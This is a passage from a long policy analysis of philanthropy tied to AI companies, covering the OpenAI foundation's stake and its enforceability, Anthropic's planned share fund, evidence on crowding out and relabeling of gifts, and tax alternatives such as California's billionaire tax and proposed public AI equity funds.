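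These terms have gaps. Bonta gets 21 days' warning of a change but can't veto it, so he would still have to persuade a judge to stop it. The foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, which its board can give up. None of the agreement's 28 points sets an amount, cause or payout date for grants. In the Blue Cross case, officials obtained a plan for selling the shares and separate foundations to spend the money. For OpenAI, officials put control over AI safety first, which made sense if they worried more about the technology than about the grants.

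### Whether 26% was enough

The foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her on the deal, and Bonta made his consent conditional on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. Neither the Delaware announcement nor the California agreement includes a valuation that outsiders could check.

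A rough comparison is the $97.4 billion that a group led by Elon Musk offered in February 2025 for the nonprofit's assets, including control of OpenAI. The board refused. Weeks later, SoftBank's investment valued the whole company at $300 billion, so the offer was about a third of the company's value. The nonprofit's 26% stake is a smaller fraction, but it also kept control, which it would have given up under Musk's offer. Whether it got a fair deal therefore depends on how much that control is worth in practice.

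### What the foundation has promised and paid

When the restructuring closed, the foundation committed its $25 billion to health and AI resilience without setting a deadline. The $1 billion for the year from March 2026 includes early spending from that sum. Taylor wrote only that the foundation "expects" to invest the $1 billion, so the board can revise the figure. Neither sum appears in the agreement with California, so Bonta couldn't use the agreement to ask a judge to order payment.

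The foundation has funded health datasets, AI resilience and its jobs program. It has also funded community groups through two $50 million rounds of its People-First AI Fund.

Nearly 3,000 organizations applied to the first round. In December 2025 the foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 of them, an average of about $195,000, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. It later gave the remaining $9.5 million to a handful of others, mostly in health, including Dollar For, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven. In October 2026 the foundation awarded $50 million to 163 nonprofits in the second round, an average of about $307,000, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). One is a legal aid office in Bakersfield, California, that is testing AI tools for taking on new clients.

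The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI tools or none, which weakens the suspicion that the fund exists to find customers for ChatGPT. The fund's second round focused on local services, the arts and journalism, so it did little for safety research and only indirectly helped people who had lost jobs. The two rounds together equal about 0.06% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025.

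A grant becomes binding when the foundation signs an agreement with the recipient, which could then sue for the money. Before that, an attorney general who wanted to force the foundation to spend would have to argue that the board was neglecting its charitable duty. The board could reply that it serves the mission by controlling OpenAI, whatever it spends on grants. That argument is strong for a foundation that started making large grants this year, but it would weaken if the foundation left a fortune unspent for decades.

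### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Some critics wanted the nonprofit's assets to go to a separate foundation, as happened in the Blue Cross case. One of them, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that the existing nonprofit had failed to control the business and could not be trusted to start doing so. After the deal, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values.

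OpenAI replied that it kept the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and both attorneys general, and that the foundation will have more money for its work as the company grows.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but could not keep him out. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

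Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the safety committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* counted nine shared directors out of 11, and by that count the foundation met the minimum exactly. Having a majority of directors who are not on the company's board would answer much of the critics' complaint without taking control from the foundation. It would also make the foundation's free access to the company's models and staff more useful, because most of the people deciding what the foundation needs would no longer help run the company that has to provide it.

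A board that guards a company's mission can also lose to the company's owner. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever later overrode that board on sales in the West Bank, and the brand's chief executive lost his job after a dispute over its politics. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever then spun off its ice cream business. The OpenAI foundation is in a stronger position because it appoints the company's directors and has the backing of attorneys general. But the foundation's own directors would still have to be willing to oppose the company.

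### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic had no nonprofit to convert, so it needed no attorney general's consent for its Public Benefit Fund. It announced the fund on October 18, 2026, eight days before it published its registration statement. The fund, an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns, would start with 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Anthropic made the plan subject to stockholder approval, and Pollard still described it as a plan in late November.

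Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline, recipients or payment schedule for its 5% share fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), and it has promised to explain later who will govern the fund. The only firm limit on the fund's use is that the shares won't pay for lobbying or political donations.

If the baseline were $1 trillion, the fund's 5% would be worth $50 billion at the start. At a value of $1.5 trillion, the board could raise the stake to 7%, making it worth $105 billion instead of $75 billion. The board would therefore decide where $30 billion went. The next step might come at $2 trillion or $2.25 trillion, depending on whether Anthropic measures each rise from the baseline or from the previous step.

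Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026 and at about $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading. If Anthropic chose the earlier figure as its baseline, it may already have reached the first step, but if it chose the later one, its value would have to rise to about $2.25 trillion.

A company that holds its own shares through a subsidiary has not really parted with them. Delaware law generally bars a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, and the shares don't dilute other stockholders until they reach an outsider. If Anthropic failed, its creditors could claim whatever the subsidiary still held, but not shares that already belonged to a separate charity. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion in cash from its offering and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). But it has promised the fund only shares, so the fund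 must sell them or receive dividends before it can pay anyone.

*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, calling the plan "more of an intention to do things in the future." Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy welcomed the commitment but said he wouldn't get excited until he saw what happened. Anthropic responds that an ordinary company can move between grants to nonprofits and direct payments to people.

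Mittendorf agrees that a charity could not make some of those payments. But a charity can send cash directly to poor households, as GiveDirectly does, and it could also pay laid-off workers who were in financial need. It could not pay a dividend to every American adult regardless of need, so Anthropic's reason is good only if it is considering something like that.

Anthropic could also have kept its flexibility while giving up the shares. In 2022 the family that owned the outdoor clothing company Patagonia gave 98% of the company's stock, all of it non-voting, to a nonprofit that fights climate change and can lobby as well as make grants. Donors get no income tax deduction for gifts to that type of nonprofit, but the family can't take the shares back.

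### Which promises hold

ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the fund, the founders' pledges and the employee match together commit about 20% of the company's shares to the public good. Those three promises differ greatly in legal force, and so do the OpenAI foundation's. The table starts with the weakest.

| Type of promise | Example | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
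|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable pledge | The Anthropic founders' 80% | Nobody | The donor can withdraw it |
| Company's announced plan | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Investors, if the company misled them | The board can change its mind |
| Charity's announced plan | The OpenAI foundation's $25 billion | An attorney general, but only in an extreme case | No deadline, though the money must stay charitable |
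| Signed contract | A grant agreement; probably Anthropic's match for its staff | The other party | Covers only what the contract names |
| Agreement with an attorney general | California's terms for OpenAI | The attorney general, in court | A later attorney general could agree to end it |
| Charitable purpose | The OpenAI foundation's shares | Attorneys general and courts | Often too broad to favor any cause |

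A promise that is hard to escape may still deliver little. The OpenAI foundation's charitable purpose comes last in the table because directors can't drop it and no attorney general can waive it alone, yet it doesn't require any grants to safety research. A signed $10 million grant to a named laboratory is easier to escape in principle, but the laboratory knows what it will get and when.

Anthropic's legal form adds little protection for outsiders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic has written that the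 form makes it legal for directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable for doing so. A company can also give up the status. Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by the following year.

State enforcement is also limited by staff and money. A 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School found only about 350 full-time staff overseeing charities across all the states that responded. One review of a company as large as OpenAI could use up a small office's budget, so the clause that makes OpenAI pay for Bonta's experts is worth copying.

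### When officials have leverage

Attorneys general got terms from OpenAI because they could block the restructuring it wanted. They have had less influence since the deal closed. California can still enforce the terms OpenAI signed, but it can't easily add a payout schedule that it didn't ask for before the closing.

Regulators have a similar opportunity when a merger needs their approval. In 2004 the health insurer Anthem wanted to merge with WellPoint, the company that had grown out of Blue Cross of California. The state's insurance commissioner first refused, then approved the deal after the companies promised more than $200 million for health programs and investment in poor communities. Antitrust officials would struggle to justify a condition about charitable gifts, because they review a merger's effect on competition.

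Governments can also use a license or permit as a bargaining point, but no US agency licenses companies to develop AI models in general. Local governments do approve data centers, but the Supreme Court has held that conditions on a land permit must relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportionate to them. A county could ask a developer to pay for water pipes, or perhaps for local job training, but probably not for research on controlling AI.

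A stock market listing gives officials almost no power over charitable giving. The Securities and Exchange Commission checks what a company tells investors, not whether its plans are good for the public, so Anthropic was able to go public without settling how its fund would be governed. No state could have required it to settle this first, because the company has been a business from the start and its founders' shares are their own property until they give them away.

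OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. An ordinary sale of shares doesn't require the 21-day notice unless it changes who controls the company, its mission or the foundation's special rights. If OpenAI wants to change any of those to suit new investors, Bonta or his successor could ask in return for a grant timetable and a majority of separate foundation directors. A new attorney general's term begins in January 2027, so the official who negotiates may not be the one who signed the original agreement.

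## Testing whether a policy added money, and comparing it with a tax

Suppose Congress passes a tax break for gifts to AI safety research in 2027, and those gifts double by 2029. The increase alone wouldn't show that the tax break worked, because the Anthropic founders might have given more anyway once their lock-up ended. Officials would also need to check whether donors had moved the money from other charities, whether other funders had pulled back, and whether grantees had renamed work they already did. Even if the tax break did add money for safety research, taxing the same fortunes might do more good.

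### Whether total giving rose

The best evidence that gifts to one cause need not reduce gifts to others comes from emergency appeals. In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017) studied six nationwide appeals that a group of 13 British aid charities launched between 2009 and 2014. They had the date, amount and recipient of every gift that 107,559 people made through accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation. They compared giving in the 20 weeks after each appeal with giving in ordinary weeks, allowing for the season.

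In the first five weeks, gifts to the appeal charities were almost five times their usual level, and over the full 20 weeks they averaged about 71% above it. Gifts to all other charities rose 10% at first, then fell below normal, and were unchanged over the whole period. Total giving rose by almost 7%. Gifts to health charities fell by about 5%, however, so an unchanged total for other charities can hide losses at some of them.

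An evaluator who stopped after five weeks would have concluded that the appeals helped every charity. Evaluators could easily make the same mistake with a tax credit, since donors can bring forward gifts they had planned for later years. The accounts work much like donor-advised funds, because donors can't take back what they pay in. The researchers tracked gifts out of the accounts, not payments into them, so part of the 7% may be money that people had already set aside for charity.

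It is less clear why other charities gained at first. In 2017 the researchers rejected the idea that the appeals simply reminded people to give, because only people who gave to the disaster appeals also gave more elsewhere. By 2022 Sarah Smith favored the reminder explanation, according to the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022). If she is right, we shouldn't expect the same effect from a tax credit that gets no television coverage.

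American data support the same conclusion. *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) studied giving after the 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person in the United States from 2002 to 2017. Because nobody can predict where a tornado will strike, the paper could compare giving in the same places in years with and without one. People who lived in the affected state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path gave about $2.2 million more for each death, though the plausible range runs from almost nothing to over $4 million. Charities based near those donors showed no drop in donations.

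Deryugina and Marx used tax returns, which showed how much each area deducted for donations but not which charities received them, so they couldn't check whether charities in other states lost money. Some of the extra giving may also be money that would not otherwise have gone to charity. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found that in the six weeks after foreign disasters, gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% while political donations fell by 18.8%.

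These studies show that people don't give a fixed amount each year, but they are weaker evidence about a tax credit. A disaster creates a new and visible need, while a credit lowers the price of giving to a cause that donors could already support. Arizona's credit, which mostly moved gifts between charities, is therefore the closer precedent. Increasing total giving would be even harder with the Anthropic founders, because if they give exactly the 80% they pledged, every extra dollar they give to safety research comes from another charity.

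Congress could build a better test into the law by limiting the credits available each year, choosing among donors by lottery if too many applied, and comparing the winners with the losers. Suppose 2,000 AI employees each apply for $250,000 of credits, and a $250 million limit covers half of them. If after four years the winners have given an average of $3 million to all charities and the losers $2.8 million, the credit has added $200,000 of giving per winner at a cost of $250,000. Losers would have to wait until the four years ended to apply again. Otherwise, some would hold back gifts in the hope of winning next time. The method can't work for a group as small as seven founders.

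### Whether other funders pulled back

When a government adds money, other donors may give less, which economists call crowding out. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, examined the tax returns of 8,062 US charities, mostly in social services, housing and food aid, from 1985 to 2002. A disaster can hide crowding out by raising grants and private gifts together, so the study relied on changes in funding that could be traced to causes outside the charity.

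For every extra $1,000 a charity received in government grants, private gifts to it fell by $727. Donors hardly reacted to the grants themselves, and if anything gave $45 more. But the charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which lost it $772 in gifts. Counting the money saved on fundraising, it ended up only $410 better off. This suggests a cheap remedy, since a grant could require the charity to keep up its fundraising.

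British evidence is more encouraging. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) uses 5,071 applications for UK National Lottery grants to compare charities that won with similar ones that lost, including those that narrowly missed out. Grants did not crowd out other income overall, and small charities that won were more likely to survive. Most applicants wanted money for a new project, and the typical grant to a small charity was more than twice its yearly income. Crowding out was greatest among the largest charities, for which a grant was a trivial sum.

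Most AI safety groups resemble the British charities that gained, but they depend on a few large funders who read their budgets closely and would notice federal money at once. If the government matched gifts to a laboratory and Coefficient Giving moved its own grant from that laboratory to a neglected one, the field would still gain. If Coefficient moved the grant to another cause, the match would mostly fund that cause. An evaluator therefore has to track each large funder's total spending on safety, as well as the budgets of the groups that receive public money.

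Governments can also cut their own funding when money arrives from elsewhere. Andreoni and colleagues cite a study of US states that started lotteries to pay for education between 1989 and 2008. The lotteries raised money, but education spending did not rise significantly. Job training could have the same problem because RAISE US works through state governments. If donors give a state $50 million for training and the state then cuts its own training budget by $30 million, training funding rises by only $20 million. Donors can make their money conditional on the state maintaining its spending, and evaluators can check the state's budget over the following years.

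### Whether old work got a new name

A subsidy for safety research also rewards anyone who can describe existing work as safety research. For example, a university laboratory might spend $10 million a year, $2 million of it on safety. After Congress creates a credit, the laboratory could report $7 million of safety work while keeping the same 40 staff and the same $10 million budget, so the $5 million increase would come only from relabeling.

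China taxed companies at a lower rate if they spent more than a set share of their sales on research. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) that other expenses relabeled as research made up about 24% of the research spending that companies reported. One clue was that companies just above the threshold reported unusually low administrative costs, which suggested that they had counted some of those costs as research.

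An evaluator could look for the same clue in AI safety, where safety spending rises by as much as spending in a neighboring category, such as general machine learning or cybersecurity, falls. Payroll records would show whether a group hired people or changed their job titles. Reviewers could also classify a mixed sample of projects from before and after the policy without knowing the dates. If they judged the later "safety" projects to be less about safety, the label was being used more loosely.

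Worker support needs different evidence, because a community college could rename its computer course "AI transition training" and enroll the same students as before. Officials could detect this by counting the recently laid-off people on the course and checking their earnings a year later. For either cause, officials need to set the definition and collect three years of figures under it before the funding starts.

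### What outsiders can trace

Each route for giving leaves a different trail, and none shows the whole path from the donor to the work.

| Route | What the public can trace | What a test would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gift to a public charity | The charity's total gifts for the year | Who gave, and what the donor gave elsewhere |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsor's totals, and its larger US grants by recipient | Which account paid for each grant, and when that donor paid in |
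| Private foundation | Each grant, with its recipient, amount and purpose | What happened to grants that went into a donor-advised fund |
| Giving company | Whatever the owner or the recipients publish | Nearly everything |
| Charity that owns part of an AI company | Its larger US grants by recipient | The timetable for money it has promised but not paid |

Even the best of these records arrive late. A foundation that makes a grant in January 2028 reports it on a return due in May 2029, with a possible six-month extension, so the public may not see the grant for almost two years. Reported giving also includes money that has not yet reached the charities that will use it. Allardice and Goldberg note that 11 of the 20 US charities that raise the most money sponsor donor-advised funds, so a sharp rise in "gifts to charity" may show only that donors have put money into these funds.

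Testing whether a policy added money requires only a few facts. Each donor who uses the tax break needs an anonymous number that stays the same at every sponsor, foundation and giving company. The records under that number must show the date and value of each payment into these intermediaries, and the date, amount, recipient and purpose of each payment to a working charity. Transfers between intermediaries need a separate mark so that nobody counts them as grants. The records must start about three years before the policy does.

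These records don't have to be public. The Charities Aid Foundation removed names and addresses from its records and let Scharf and colleagues use them on a secure server, and the Internal Revenue Service could do the same. The IRS already receives a form for large gifts of shares that names the recipient, so it mainly lacks records of what happens after the shares reach an intermediary. Congress could require those records from anyone who claims a credit. The IRS would still learn nothing about owners of giving companies who claim no tax break, and the tax break may be too small to persuade owners with very large fortunes to take part.

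### What the public gives up for a $1 billion gift

Even if a policy passes every test, the public still pays for it, partly through tax that the founder would otherwise have owed. The table follows $1 billion of shares with a basis of almost zero, owned by a Californian in the top tax brackets. It leaves out estate tax, California's own deduction, and the tax on any shares sold to pay a wealth tax.

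| What the founder does | Governments receive | Charities receive | Founder has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the shares | $0 | $0 | $1 billion |
| Keeps them and pays a one-time 5% wealth tax | $50 million | $0 | $950 million |
| Sells them | $371 million | $0 | $629 million |
| Gives them away after reaching the deduction limits | $0 | $1 billion | $0 |
| Gives them away with a full 35% deduction | −$350 million | $1 billion | $350 million |

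Compared with a sale, the gift costs the public $371 million, or $721 million if the founder can use the whole deduction. In exchange, $1 billion goes to charitable purposes that the founder chooses. The gift is worthwhile for the public if a dollar the charity spends does at least 37% as much good as a dollar of public spending, or 72% with the full deduction. If the founder would never have sold, the gift costs the public much less.

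A gift can do less good than a tax if it is delayed. If a safety grant loses 20% of its usefulness each year while the money grows by 7%, a gift delayed by a little over six years does less good than the $371 million would have done if the government had spent it on safety immediately. With the full deduction, the same is true after just over two years. But neither Congress nor California would have to spend the tax on safety.

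This comparison counts dollars and leaves out who gets to decide, which is the main objection to subsidized giving among political philosophers.

### Who should decide

Rob Reich, who teaches political philosophy at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power and deserves the scrutiny that a democracy gives to other forms of power. Foundations answer to neither customers nor voters, and they can last forever. Taxpayers subsidize them, and because the deduction is worth more to people in higher tax brackets, the public contributes most to the choices of people who already have the most influence. A founder with a usable deduction could direct $721 million that would otherwise be paid in tax to a single laboratory, while 535 elected members would have a say if Congress spent the same sum.

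Reich nevertheless defends foundations because of the same independence that makes him suspicious of them. Companies have to show profits and politicians have to face elections, so both avoid experiments that might fail or take 20 years to pay off. A foundation can run such experiments, publish the results and leave voters to decide whether to adopt the idea on a large scale. On this view, society tolerates the foundation's independence because it gets discoveries in return.

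That defense fits long-term research on controlling AI, and trials of wage insurance that a state could later take over. It doesn't fit a permanent private income-support program, which would make millions of people's basic security depend on the donors' judgment, or an unspent endowment, which tests nothing. The condition that the results be public also matters, because voters can't act on results that a foundation keeps to itself.

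Others defend private money by arguing that governments can be slow or have interests of their own. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse, for example. A government that buys AI for its military and wants its own companies to lead the world may be reluctant to fund research that finds faults in them. Privately funded researchers can study those faults without worrying about the next government budget.

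The weakness of this argument is that many of the largest safety donors have their own conflict of interest, because they hold stakes in AI companies. A safety field with both public and private funders would be harder for either to silence than one with a single source of money, provided the two didn't fund the same few groups.

### California's billionaire tax

California voters recently had the chance to choose a tax instead. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of residents with at least $1 billion. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, the tax would have applied to the whole fortune, not only the part above the threshold. It would have covered people who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, so nobody could avoid it by moving before the vote.

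The health care workers' union behind the measure estimated that it would raise $100 billion. *California's Tax Showdown* (Delfin, 2026) reports that about 200 people would have paid, and that 90% of the money would have gone to health care for low-income Californians and the rest to food assistance and education. None of the money was for AI safety or retraining.

If all seven Anthropic founders were California residents on that date, together they would have owed about $7 billion in tax at the offering price. Their pledge is worth 16 times as much, so the tax would have raised more only if they gave less than about 6% of what they promised. But the tax would have been due in 2027, whereas the pledge has no deadline.

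The measure lost by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed it from early on and still opposed it after the union's late offer to cut the rate to 2%. The main practical risk was that rich residents might leave and California would lose their future income tax (California Budget & Policy Center, *Billionaire Tax Explained*). The residency date was meant to limit that risk, but opponents would probably have challenged it in court.

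Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars future state taxes on people's financial assets. The union plans to try again in 2028, but it would have to persuade voters to reverse Proposition 42, because legislators can't override it.

Taxes on high incomes did much better in the same election. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Californians extended higher rates on incomes above $371,000, Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted a graduated income tax. AI employees will owe these taxes when they sell shares. Founders who keep their shares or give them away will owe little, because neither produces taxable income, so the taxes voters accept are mostly ones that people with fortunes in stock can postpone.

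### A public fund of AI shares

A government could also take shares directly. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in stock to a new federal fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would pay dividends to the public and support housing and other needs. Congress has not passed the bill.

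President Trump had said earlier that month that the government might take stakes in AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and Anthropic has stayed out. A donation would be easier to defend in court than a compulsory transfer. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that congressional researchers warned of constitutional challenges to Sanders's plan. Two likely grounds for a challenge are the rule that the government must pay for property it takes and the limits on federal taxes on property.

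The sums would be far larger than the founders' pledge. Half of Anthropic was worth about $750 billion on its first day of trading. Spending 4% of that each year would provide $30 billion, enough to give 1.2 million displaced workers the $25,000 package of training and income support. Like the donors' fortunes, the fund would shrink if the AI boom collapsed.

A transfer on that scale would also take money from charity. If Anthropic met the tax by issuing new shares and its total value didn't change, each existing share would lose half its value, and the founders' pledge would fall from $112 billion to $56 billion. The OpenAI foundation's stake would likewise fall from 26% to 13%. Congress could instead exempt charities and collect the shares from other owners. Founders would then have a strong reason to donate before the law took effect.

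*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook their benefits for civic life. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) objects that the government would control the companies and have a reason never to let them fail. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the companies may want a sovereign wealth fund as insurance against regulation.

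Kimball and Zuckerman start from different positions but worry about the same conflict of interest. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever its regulators delayed a dangerous model. Non-voting shares would limit its control but not that loss. Selling the shares over several years and buying a broad mix of investments would reduce the conflict, though the public would then give up part of any later gains from AI. Until the shares were sold, safety researchers would have good reason to want some of their funding from sources other than the government and the companies it partly owned.
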